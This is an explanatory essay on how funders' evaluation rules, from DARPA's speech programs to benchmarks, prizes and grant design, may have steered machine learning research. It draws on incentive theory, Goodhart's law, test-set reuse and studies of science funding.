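# How Funders' Evaluation Rules Have Steered Machine Learning Research

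## What a funder's evaluation framework is and what steering would mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that people wrote. Much of the public money for it has been tied to tests. An agency or foundation picks a problem, supplies example data, chooses how to score the answers, and considers the scores when deciding whom to fund. American defense funders adopted this arrangement for speech recognition in the mid-1980s, and it spread to translation, face recognition and most of the rest of the field. Accounts differ on whether the tests changed which methods researchers built, merely showed which methods were better, or brought forward results that were coming anyway. The answer matters to those who now fund AI safety research, since they too must choose tests.

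DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the dominant funder in this history. The government founded it as ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Sputnik launch. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, is its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) recounts that DARPA has often paid NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is the government's measurement laboratory, to collect data and run contests. Philanthropies fund similar work on a smaller scale. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a contest to detect essays written by language models, which offered over $110,000 in prizes and received money from the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.

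### The parts of an evaluation framework

An invented program shows the parts. Suppose a foundation wants farmers to be able to diagnose sick cassava plants with a phone. Its call for proposals has to settle five things:

- **Task:** given one photograph of a leaf, say whether the leaf is healthy or which of four diseases it has.
- **Data:** 25,000 labeled photographs from research stations, of which the teams get 20,000 and the foundation keeps 5,000 for the test.
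- **Metric:** the percentage of test leaves that a system names correctly.
- **Pass mark:** 90 percent within eighteen months.
- **Consequence:** teams above the mark get a second contract and the rest leave the program.

Together these make up the evaluation framework, and each could affect what the teams build. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 test leaves are healthy. A program that labels every leaf "healthy" scores 80 percent. If the rarest disease accounts for 50 leaves, a team that ignores it loses one percentage point. If the foundation instead averages the success rates on the five conditions, the always-healthy program drops to 20 percent (100 on one condition, zero on four), and the rarest disease counts for as much as all the healthy leaves together. Changing only the scoring rule therefore changes what a team would sensibly work on next.

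The other parts of the framework have less visible effects. Research stations photograph the leaves in good light, so teams earn no points for handling mud and cheap cameras. An eighteen-month deadline favors a method that already reaches 85 percent over one that is at 60 percent now but might reach 97 in five years. The wording of the task excludes any system that would ask the farmer a question.

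The foundation's percentage is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the funder wants, which here is a correct diagnosis in a real field. A score's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure, can be very poor. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) report their colleague Jack Godfrey's observation that systems did much better in standard academic contests than on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. Netflix had a similar experience after offering $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in predicting how customers would rate films. It paid the prize in 2009 but never used the winning system, a blend of 104 algorithms. Orr and Kang report that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and that Netflix had by then moved into streaming, where viewing data were more informative than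 ratings.

A benchmark is narrower than an evaluation framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that represent a task and that a community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also includes a public leaderboard that ranks the entries in its definition. A benchmark can exist without anyone requiring it or paying for it. A funder's framework attaches a consequence to the score, usually with a pass mark.

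### The common task framework and the sequestered test set

The version that DARPA made standard is called the common task framework. Raji and colleagues, following earlier work by Donoho, list three elements: a public set of training examples with the right answers marked, enrolled competitors who all try to learn the same prediction rule from those examples, and a referee who scores their submitted rules. The referee keeps the test examples hidden, because a program can memorize answers it has seen.

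An episode from the 1960s, none of it ordered by a funder, shows why a shared test was worth having. Handwriting recognition researchers were each testing their own methods on their own samples. W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, collected characters from 50 writers and tried other people's methods on them. One method with a published accuracy of 78.4 percent got only 19.6 percent on the Bell Labs characters. Highleyman then mailed the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that it made a poor permanent standard. W. W. Bledsoe, a co-author of the method that scored 19.6 percent, trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

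Hiding the answers is not always enough, because a team that may submit many times can make a small change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat. Researchers call this hill-climbing, and on a fixed test set it can produce a system that works well on those particular examples and little else. Netflix guarded against it by keeping a second, private test set. Government programs often go further and use a sequestered test set. An outside evaluator holds the data and runs the systems, so the competing teams never handle it. DARPA and IARPA call the teams under contract performers, and a separate test and evaluation team designs and runs the tests. Most of machine learning did not keep its test sets private. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that practitioners put them on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed keeping them locked away.

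### Funding before metrics

For roughly its first quarter-century in AI, DARPA used almost none of this evaluation framework. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing work from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that grants of two to three million dollars a year then went to leading figures at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon for three decades, with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the recipients, remembered 20 or 30 grant holders meeting with ARPA staff to help plan the agency's next year or two of projects. When researchers put clumsy military justifications in their proposals, the staff replaced them with better ones, which the researchers never saw. Senior language researchers interviewed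 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) spoke of "patient money" and of demonstrations judged only by how much they amazed the audience.

Koch and Peterson quote a passage on how program managers judged research from Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of DARPA's machine-intelligence program of 1983 to 1993. Many managers lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the work they funded, and grantees had an understanding that they would not embarrass one another in front of them. Managers therefore watched presenters for signs of nervousness, favoring projects whose presenters spoke confidently and held the room's attention over those whose presenters faltered. The other grantees' facial expressions were the best guide available. This account describes the 1980s, when scored tests were already starting elsewhere in the agency, and it may not be fair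 to apply it to the 1960s.

Church and Hestness describe where this led, drawing on Church's own experience. Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s, when funding was easy to get. Each new proposal promised more than the last, and at the end of each round researchers declared the old problems solved. By 1988, grammar was officially one of them. At a conference that year, Church presented a program that labeled words as nouns, verbs and so on. This problem had supposedly been solved long before, but the audience was grateful for something that worked.

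Funding without metrics also favored some methods over others. Feigenbaum conceded that outsiders saw an "in" group, and that students of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon or Marvin Minsky belonged to it. All three worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. When DARPA introduced scores, it replaced one influence on the choice of methods with another, so the earlier period should not be treated as a baseline of free inquiry.

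### Pierce's two attacks

The old arrangement first lost credibility in language technology. In 1966, a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John R. Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, reported on machine translation. Its report, known as ALPAC after the committee's initials, was polite but pessimistic. Church and Liberman (2021) note in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that translation became less popular afterwards, especially with American funding agencies.

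Pierce's 1969 letter on speech recognition, "Whither Speech Recognition?", was much ruder. It compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, summarizes his argument that people catch very little of what reaches their ears and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. A general speech recognizer would therefore need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which no machine of the time came near. Pierce also complained that all the money had bought no basic, clear and certain knowledge. A funder could do nothing about the first point but could act on the second, which was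 a complaint about evaluation.

Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it only some years later. Koch and Peterson hold that Pierce largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition in 1972–1975. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, also blames Pierce for the lack of funding. He maintains that when the DARPA program manager Charles Wayne restarted funding in the mid-1980s, no program could have won support in America without an emphasis on evaluation. These accounts are plausible but less independent than they seem, because Koch and Peterson drew on a history that Mark Liberman gave them, and Liberman and Church write together.

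### Steering, selection and acceleration

After five years, every team in the cassava program might be using neural networks, which learn by adjusting very large numbers of internal weights. This could have come about in three different ways.

Steering is the claim that, without this task, metric and pass mark, the teams would have built something else, perhaps a system that reasons from botanists' lists of symptoms. Their use of networks may instead be the result of selection or acceleration. In selection, one laboratory already had a better method, a network, before the foundation published its call, and the rest copied it once they saw the scores. In acceleration, the whole field was already moving toward networks, and the foundation's money and data got it there two years early.

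Different observations would distinguish selection, acceleration and steering. To test for selection, one would check when the method first worked and whether it also wins under other reasonable metrics. If the program accelerated research, groups outside it should arrive at the same methods later, closing the gap. If it steered research, the gap should stay open, and designs should change when the funder changes the metric while the problem stays the same. These comparisons need outsiders whom the program has not influenced, who are hard to find because researchers without its funding soon start using a popular test too.

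Real cases rarely fit neatly into either selection or steering. In DARPA's speech tests of the late 1980s, a statistical method from the 1960s beat hand-written rules, which looks like selection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* makes the stronger claim that DARPA's authority and money fostered the whole shift from symbolic AI to machine learning. Both can be true if recognition brings investment and investment shapes later research. Donoho makes a similar argument about 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled photographs. Donoho contends that other designs, easier to explain and cheaper to run, could have produced the same jump, and that if someone had entered one, the next decade's money might have gone to its descendants. This is conjecture made with hindsight, which Donoho offers as opinion. *The Social Structure of Scientific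 Evaluation* proposes a mechanism that would make such a lead last. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and because these networks are hard to understand, people have little except the benchmark to judge them by.

Testimony tends to mix claims about acceleration, selection and steering. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the community might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), and that perhaps it would not have done so even now. The delay of "many more years" concerns acceleration, while "embrace" refers to recognition and therefore to selection. Only the possibility that the community would still not have embraced deep learning comes close to steering.

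### Three channels of influence

A framework can influence researchers through money. In the speech competitions that Koch and Peterson describe, the winner got the grant and everyone had to share their methods. Donoho notes that winners of later challenges sometimes received further DARPA contracts. If money were the only influence, the effect should be strongest among teams the funder pays and should fade when their contracts end.

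Feedback from a funder's tests can also influence researchers the funder does not pay. Orr and Kang report that some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. Before common tests, a language researcher might see new experimental results twice a year. With a scored dataset on the laboratory's own computer, the researcher could check an idea every hour. A researcher who looks at one number all day will probably drop ideas that do not improve it, whoever pays the salary.

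Datasets and metrics can also outlive the program that produced them, so a funder's choice can constrain people who have never heard of the funder. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs reworked a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, which became one of the most famous datasets in machine learning. A researcher who had counted dataset use told AIhub that datasets from about 12 institutions accounted for half or more of all use in the field, and that many of these datasets were made for a different task from the one they are now used for.

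### The missing counterfactual

Nobody can observe what would have happened if DARPA had kept funding people on trust in the 1980s, and it is not clear that this is the right comparison. If Church is correct that only a scored program could have won support, the alternative to scored funding was no funding, and almost any later progress would count as an effect of the framework. Someone designing a program today has the narrower question of what would have happened under a different metric.

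Some evidence suggests that shared tests would have spread without DARPA. Information retrieval, the study of search, had used them since the 1960s, and biologists have run a contest in predicting protein structure since 1994 without prompting from the Pentagon. Raji and colleagues trace the common task framework partly to Fred Jelinek at IBM, whereas Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager. Faster computers and more plentiful digital text also helped statistical methods, regardless of what funders did.

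Nobody can rerun the research under a different metric, so the case for steering has to rest on partial evidence. Incentive theory can predict which way a score should push a team, but seldom how hard. Archives and interviews can date a method and record what people believed they were responding to, but people who benefited from a change are overrepresented among those who describe it. Publication counts show when attention moved from one method to another across a field, but cheaper computing can produce the same pattern. Re-scoring studies, which apply several metrics to the same finished systems, can show whether a different metric would have selected a different winner, but not what teams would have built had they known that metric beforehand. Competitions that changed their rules partway come closest to an experiment, because the problem and many of the entrants stay the same while the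 score changes. Programs' own reports give the most detail about what teams built under a given metric, but the people who write them usually have a reason to call the program a success.

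## What incentive theory predicts and what studies of science funding have found

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a general version of the cassava foundation's problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asking how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only part of the work. Their opening example was a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Older models treated work as a single quantity, so they could represent only the supporters' argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gave the employee several tasks, so pay could affect how the employee divided effort among them as well as the total effort.

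In the model, an agent (the teacher or researcher) decides how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that rises ever more steeply. The principal (the employer or funder) sees a measurement x, which is the effort on the measurable task plus random error. It pays αx + β, a fixed sum β and a rate α for each measured unit. Suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only the first. If the agent does some of both and does not mind risk, the best rate is

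α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, is worth to the principal. C₂₂ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of unmeasured work rises as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is how fast that cost rises as the agent does more measured work. When the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the principal should pay the full value of the measured work. When they compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate is lower, sometimes negative. When doing one makes the other easier, the principal should pay more than the measured work is worth by itself.

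### A worked example

A researcher splits effort between e₁, work that raises a benchmark score, and e₂, work that the score misses, such as finding out why a method fails. The funder rewards e₁ at 3 per unit. It offers nothing for e₂, but the researcher cares about that work and values it at 2 per unit. Effort costs the researcher half the square of the total, so the researcher maximizes

3e₁ + 2e₂ − ½(e₁ + e₂)²

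Because the cost depends only on the total, the researcher should put all effort into e₁, which always earns the most per unit. At a total of E, a little more effort costs E per unit, so the researcher stops at E = 3. If the funder values e₁ at 1 per unit and e₂ at 2, this effort is worth 3 to the funder.

Without the metric, the researcher values only e₂ and stops at 2 units, so the funder gets 2 × 2 = 4. The metric therefore raises effort by half but cuts the funder's return by a quarter, before subtracting the cost of the reward.

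A reward below 2 changes nothing, while one just above 2 shifts all the researcher's effort to e₁. Between 2 and 4, the funder does worse than with no metric. Above 4, the researcher works so hard that e₁ alone is worth more than the lost e₂. A funder that rewards researchers with prestige might be able to offer that much. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder renovating a house, no reward is large enough. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and careless work is worthless even if it is punctual. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk, so noise in the measurement is not the reason.

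The most important assumption is that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, meaning that a unit of one raises the marginal cost of the other as much as its own. The more general cost function ½e₁² + ½e₂² + c·e₁e₂ allows the degree of substitution to vary with c. Setting c = 1 gives the cost used above, and when c is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier.

| How the two kinds of work interact | c | Effort with the metric (e₁, e₂) | Funder gets, with metric | Funder gets, without |
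|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 3, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Partial substitutes | 0.5 | 2.7, 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| No interaction | 0 | 3, 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Each helps the other | −0.5 | 5.3, 4.7 | 14.7 | 6.7 |

The same reward can hurt the funder or more than double its return, depending on how much easier or harder the measured work makes the unmeasured work. Nobody seems to have estimated this for machine learning, and it probably differs from task to task. A cassava team that writes software to find its mistakes on the test photographs can run the same software on muddy ones, which makes the unmeasured work easier. But interviewing farmers about whether they trust the diagnosis takes weeks away from tuning the network.

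The example also depends on the researcher caring about e₂. If the researcher valued it at zero, removing the metric would end all work and the funder would get nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that economists can leave out what people do without incentives when they model one task, but not when they model several. The old dispute about DARPA's funding was partly about how much researchers value unmeasured work. Licklider's trust in people makes sense if good researchers value the right unmeasured work, and Pierce's attack amounted to claiming that those in speech recognition did not.

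Besides weakening the reward, Holmstrom and Milgrom advise splitting the job, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the tasks that are hard to measure, under weak ones. A foundation could score the teams that build classifiers and give a field team a fixed grant.

The model leaves out the replacement of researchers and the differences between methods. It has a single agent whom the principal never replaces, so the metric can only have an effect by changing what that agent does. In a real program, neural networks could take over without any researcher changing methods, because the funder dropped everyone who used something else. The model also deals with effort rather than methods, so a prediction about methods requires the added assumption that some of them, such as networks that improve with tuning and more data, turn measured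 effort into score more readily than others.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the broader warning that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A widely used classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the winning score is partly luck. Suppose 100 cassava teams all have a true accuracy of 90 percent and make independent errors. On 5,000 test leaves, the best of them will score about 91 percent, but a funder that picks the winner still gets a 90 percent system. In the extremal form, the relationship between score and usefulness holds over the usual range but fails at very high scores. Going from 60 to 90 percent on the station photographs probably helps farmers, but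 going from 98 to 99 may depend on how the stations frame a leaf.

The causal form arises when the score and the goal have a common cause. Perhaps the laboratories that used to score best were those that spent time on farms, which improved both their scores and their usefulness. Once the funder pays for the score, other laboratories find ways to raise it without visiting a farm or becoming more useful. In the adversarial form, the people being tested respond to the metric in pursuit of their own aims. They can do this without cheating, like the researcher who put all three units of effort into e₁, but Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher whose school caught her passing test answers to her geography students in 1989.

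A funder can run into the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law just by choosing among finished systems, even if no one has changed what they build, so a misleading score is not evidence that the funder has steered research.

### Why hill-climbing favors small steps

The cassava program's deadline already favors the method at 85 percent over the one at 60, and hill-climbing widens the gap. Tuning a network brings small gains, and the team can keep each one. But suppose the 60 percent design lacks three parts that help only when all three are in place, and adding any one alone lowers the score. A hill-climbing team will try each part, discard it, and never build the complete design.

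Economists call this a choice between exploiting a known approach and exploring a new one. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) summarizes a model by Manso in which the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give timely feedback. The principal, here the funder, should also commit to continuing the work after poor early results, even when ending it would look sensible at the time. A benchmark gives unusually fast feedback, but the pass mark and the eighteen-month deadline remove the tolerance for early failure.

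Hill-climbing limits which designs a team keeps, but anyone can still enter a design developed another way. A group that used other funding to finish the 60 percent design could submit it and win, much as AlexNet beat earlier ImageNet results by a large margin. The bias toward small steps should therefore be strongest where frequent scores decide whether a contract continues, and weaker on an open benchmark with no deadline.

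### What happens to a reused test set

Hill-climbing also makes test scores less reliable. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test so many colors of jelly bean that one appears to be linked to acne. If a team fixes all its submissions in advance, the best score overstates true performance by at most roughly √(log k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. If each submission depends on earlier scores, the worst-case overstatement is much larger, on the order of √(k/n) for any yes-or-no problem (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*).

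With 5,000 leaves and 50 submissions, these formulas give about 3 and 10 percentage points, leaving out constant factors. A team could reach the larger figure without looking at any leaves by submitting random answers, keeping the submissions that score slightly above half, and taking a majority vote among them. The result would do well on the test but no better than chance on other leaves. Feldman and colleagues show that this danger shrinks when there are many possible answers, as with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

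Organizers can also limit what the scores reveal. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that reports a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. This keeps the published scores accurate even when teams submit many times. It should also make tiny improvements less rewarding, although a team with the unfinished 60 percent design would still get nothing.

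Overfitting has been milder in practice than in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants could check their progress on a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the result. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle's entrants knew that a fresh test was coming, however, so they had good reason not to fit the public one too closely. Teams have no such reason when a funder makes its decisions using the same test whose results it has been reporting all along, and detectors in one government security program did overfit its test rounds.

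### From a score to a conclusion

A score can be accurate for the test examples and still not support what the funder wants to conclude. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts a procedure from psychological testing to check this. The evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions that would make it follow from the score, collects evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. On this view, validity is a property of the conclusion, so the same dataset can support one conclusion but not another.

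Suppose a cassava system scores 90 percent on its test. The most modest conclusion is that it will do about as well on other photographs from the same research stations. This follows if the test leaves are a large enough random sample and the system was developed independently of them. Reusing the test set weakens that independence. To conclude that the system will work on photographs from farms, the foundation needs evidence that they resemble station photographs in the ways that affect accuracy. To conclude that the system can diagnose cassava disease, the foundation also needs a reason to think that diagnosis consists of naming one of five conditions from one picture.

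Funders need to take similar care when interpreting failure. In the Fragile Families Challenge, sociologists asked entrants to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every entry did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that they would first have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the data lacked important facts. A funder whose teams all miss the pass mark would likewise have to rule out problems with the data before concluding that the task is impossible.

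In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that rankings of models carry over from one dataset to another but scores do not. There is good evidence for the claim about rankings in image recognition. Hardt's group tested it with ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of categories as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, using images from a noisy crawl of the web. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, with the same relative improvements.

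A contest held on ImageNot would have picked the same winners from that list, which is strong evidence about selection. It is much weaker evidence about steering, because researchers had built those designs while watching their scores on ImageNet. Both datasets also use the same task and the same kind of metric, so the experiment tests only the choice of images.

Funders who worry about a narrow metric often want to add more tasks. Hardt compares ranking models across many tasks to an election in which each task is a voter, and reports that the more varied the tasks are, the more easily changes that should not matter can alter the combined ranking. On some popular benchmarks of this kind, the leading models trade places when someone adds weak ones to the list. If funders used such a ranking to award contracts, a team could lose one because someone else entered a weak model.

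### Tests that change as the systems improve

In a dynamic benchmark, annotators look for examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data for the next round. This is meant to keep the test hard and the models improving. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied how much models can improve this way under two generous assumptions, that annotators find all of the model's failures and that a perfect model exists.

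Suppose model builders can always reduce the error to 1 percent on whatever data they face. The first model is wrong on 1 percent of cases. The next round's data are half the original cases and half those failures, so a second model with 1 percent error on the mixture is wrong on at most 2 percent of the failures. The two models therefore fail on the same case at most 0.02 percent of the time. Builders train a third model in the same way and let the three vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is roughly 0.1 percent of cases at most. In general, three rounds reduce the error from ε to the order of ε².

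Further rounds may bring no improvement, because each old batch of failures becomes a smaller part of the mixture, and a model can meet the 1 percent standard overall while getting more of an old batch wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any way of weighting the batches, there is some problem on which progress stops at the order of ε². Their simulations on two popular datasets suggest that this can also happen in practice. Labeling errors make this worse. A correct model appears to fail on a mislabeled example, so the collected "failures" fill up with mislabeled examples, and the builders spend their effort on those.

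Organizers can reduce error further, to the order of ε³, if they run several dynamic benchmarks, combine the resulting models and start a new benchmark from the combination. Shirali and colleagues warn that this is much harder to organize and that going further may be impractical. A funder cannot count on keeping a test from going stale just by telling annotators to keep attacking the latest system.

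### How much it costs to move a scientist

The economic studies of science funding compared different sums of money, subjects, grant lengths or kinds of prize. None varied a technical metric, so each tests only part of the theory. The worked example assumes that a researcher moves as soon as the reward for e₁ exceeds the value of e₂. The best evidence on what it takes to move real scientists comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

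The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular subject and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used a text-matching program to score how similar these calls were to the earlier publications of scientists who might have applied, giving extra weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Myers then estimated how much more money would make up for a call being further from a scientist's past work, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist could expect.

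Getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers describes as a small difference in kind, required four times the funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra cost at $1 million a year. A change of this size stays within the range of a scientist's typical next projects. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, Myers says these range from a dengue vaccine trial in the same species to a new way of monitoring genetic changes in viruses. Similarity also dominated the decision to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

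This supports the assumption that researchers value choosing their own work, and suggests they value it highly. It counts against the idea that a modest reward is enough to redirect everyone at once. The estimate may be too high, because NIH staff told Myers that they often write calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have been avoiding those subjects for good reasons. Requests from Congress could instead make it too low, if politicians favor diseases where the science is promising. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost.

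Getting researchers to change direction probably takes less money in machine learning. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a researcher who moves from leaf photographs to chest X-rays can keep the same computers and much of the same code. Adapting to a new scoring rule also requires less change than taking up a new subject. A team working on cassava can switch from improving average accuracy to improving accuracy on each disease and still work on cassava. But Myers's similarity score does not separate a change of subject from a change of method, so the study does not directly estimate how much money it takes to get a researcher to change methods.

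### Long, tolerant grants and short, reviewed ones

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, on altering specific genes in mammalian cells. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway. When the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Azoulay and colleagues tell this story to show how much a scientist risked by ignoring the NIH. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended if the project had failed.

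A broader test used the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private research organization. HHMI appointed scientists for about five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them change projects freely. Scientists it dropped received two more years of funding. NIH grants, by contrast, typically lasted three to five years, paid for specified projects, and were hard to renew after a failure. HHMI seems to have tolerated early failure in practice. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28.3 percent at the second, and a scientist's recent output clearly affected the decision only at the second.

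Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mostly on the NIH. They removed people who had no reasonable match in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments, and compared how each group's output changed.

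HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also produced 35 percent more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues define as papers cited less than the author's least-cited earlier work. Their topics were newer and overlapped about 10 percent less with their own earlier work. The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointment and diverged only after four or five years.

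Manso's model predicts this combination of more hits, more failures and new topics, and the failures make it harder to attribute the results to HHMI simply picking stars. HHMI's judges may still have recognized people who were about to branch out. HHMI also gave generous budgets, and its scientists published no more papers per dollar than those on NIH money. Because HHMI offered long terms, tolerance of failure, feedback and freedom to change projects all at once, the study cannot show which mattered. The delay is the most useful finding for a funder of machine learning, because an eighteen-month program that compared a tolerant grant with a scored one would probably have ended before the tolerant grant showed any advantage.

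Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated two of these features with a survey experiment. They asked professors at 150 leading US research institutions how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length chosen at random, would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Longer and larger grants both reduced the emphasis on speed, but neither changed how much attention professors would give to accuracy or reliability. All the effects were small. A realistic change of 15 to 30 percent in a grant's size or length moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

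The professors also cared much more about money than about time. On average, they would give up about $50,000 to have a grant last another year. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design matters mainly because it affects who applies.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. HHMI's program did far more than lengthen a grant by 15 to 30 percent, and Myers and Tham did not vary what happens after a failure, which is central to Manso's model. Their survey respondents were also answering questions about hypothetical money. Still, if grant terms mainly affect who applies, a funder that looks only at its own grantees may believe it changed how researchers think when it actually attracted different researchers. Machine learning funders can look for this effect by checking what performers were building before they joined a program.

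### Prizes

A prize resembles a benchmark more than a grant does, because it pays only for a result. The Royal Agricultural Society of England gave awards for farm technology at annual shows from 1839 to 1939. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas compared these awards with competition entries and patents. Prizes tend to go to fields that are already exciting, so a rise in invention after a prize might have happened anyway. For some of this period, however, the Society chose its prize categories by strict rotation, so the choice did not depend on the state of the technology.

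The prizes had large effects on entry and some effect on patent quality, especially under the rotation. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* also reports that medals mattered more than money, and that a shift of inventive work from other subjects cannot explain the increase. In the terms of the worked example, total effort rose without an obvious loss elsewhere. That is closer to acceleration than to steering, and it is evidence against perfect substitutes, at least among makers of farm machinery. The study measured entry and patent quality, so it leaves open whether the Society's way of judging changed the designs inventors chose.

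The Royal Society of Arts had less success with its prizes. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economist B. Zorina Khan matched several thousand of its awards from 1750 to 1850 with patent records and inventors' biographies. The Society at first refused prizes for patented inventions, and people with commercially valuable inventions usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The Society eventually judged its efforts "futile" and turned to lobbying for patent reform.

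Machine learning has parallels to both societies. The importance of medals suggests that a place on a public leaderboard can attract people whom the funder does not pay, which fits the laboratories that joined DARPA's evaluations without DARPA money. Khan's result suggests that a company with a valuable system may prefer to sell it rather than enter a contest that requires it to share its methods. The funder's ranking would then leave that company out. Neither society offers a clean case of organizers changing how they scored the same problem, but some of DARPA's own prize competitions do.

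## Speech and language programs: what the records and participants say

DARPA set targets for speech recognition in 1971 and again in the mid-1980s, then used similar tests for written language. People who took part usually say the scores persuaded researchers to replace hand-written rules with statistical methods. Enough minutes, test instructions and progress reports survive to check much of this account.

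### The targets of 1971

The agency, then called ARPA, first wanted a machine within three years that would understand any number of speakers in real time, over background noise, with a vocabulary of ten thousand words. In ARPA's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Bill Woods of the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) recalls that the agency put the idea to a group of experts. After a couple of days of discussion, they said no, but thought an easier version might be possible in five years.

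Raj Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, lists the proposed requirements for a speech understanding system. It would accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers, who would keep to one narrow subject, a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar. Its semantic error rate had to be below 10 percent, so it could mishear a word and still pass if it got the meaning. It could use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005), in *Spoken Language Communication with Machines*, recount that ARPA went ahead against the advice of a committee headed by Pierce. The Speech Understanding Research program ran from 1971 to 1976 and cost $15 million.

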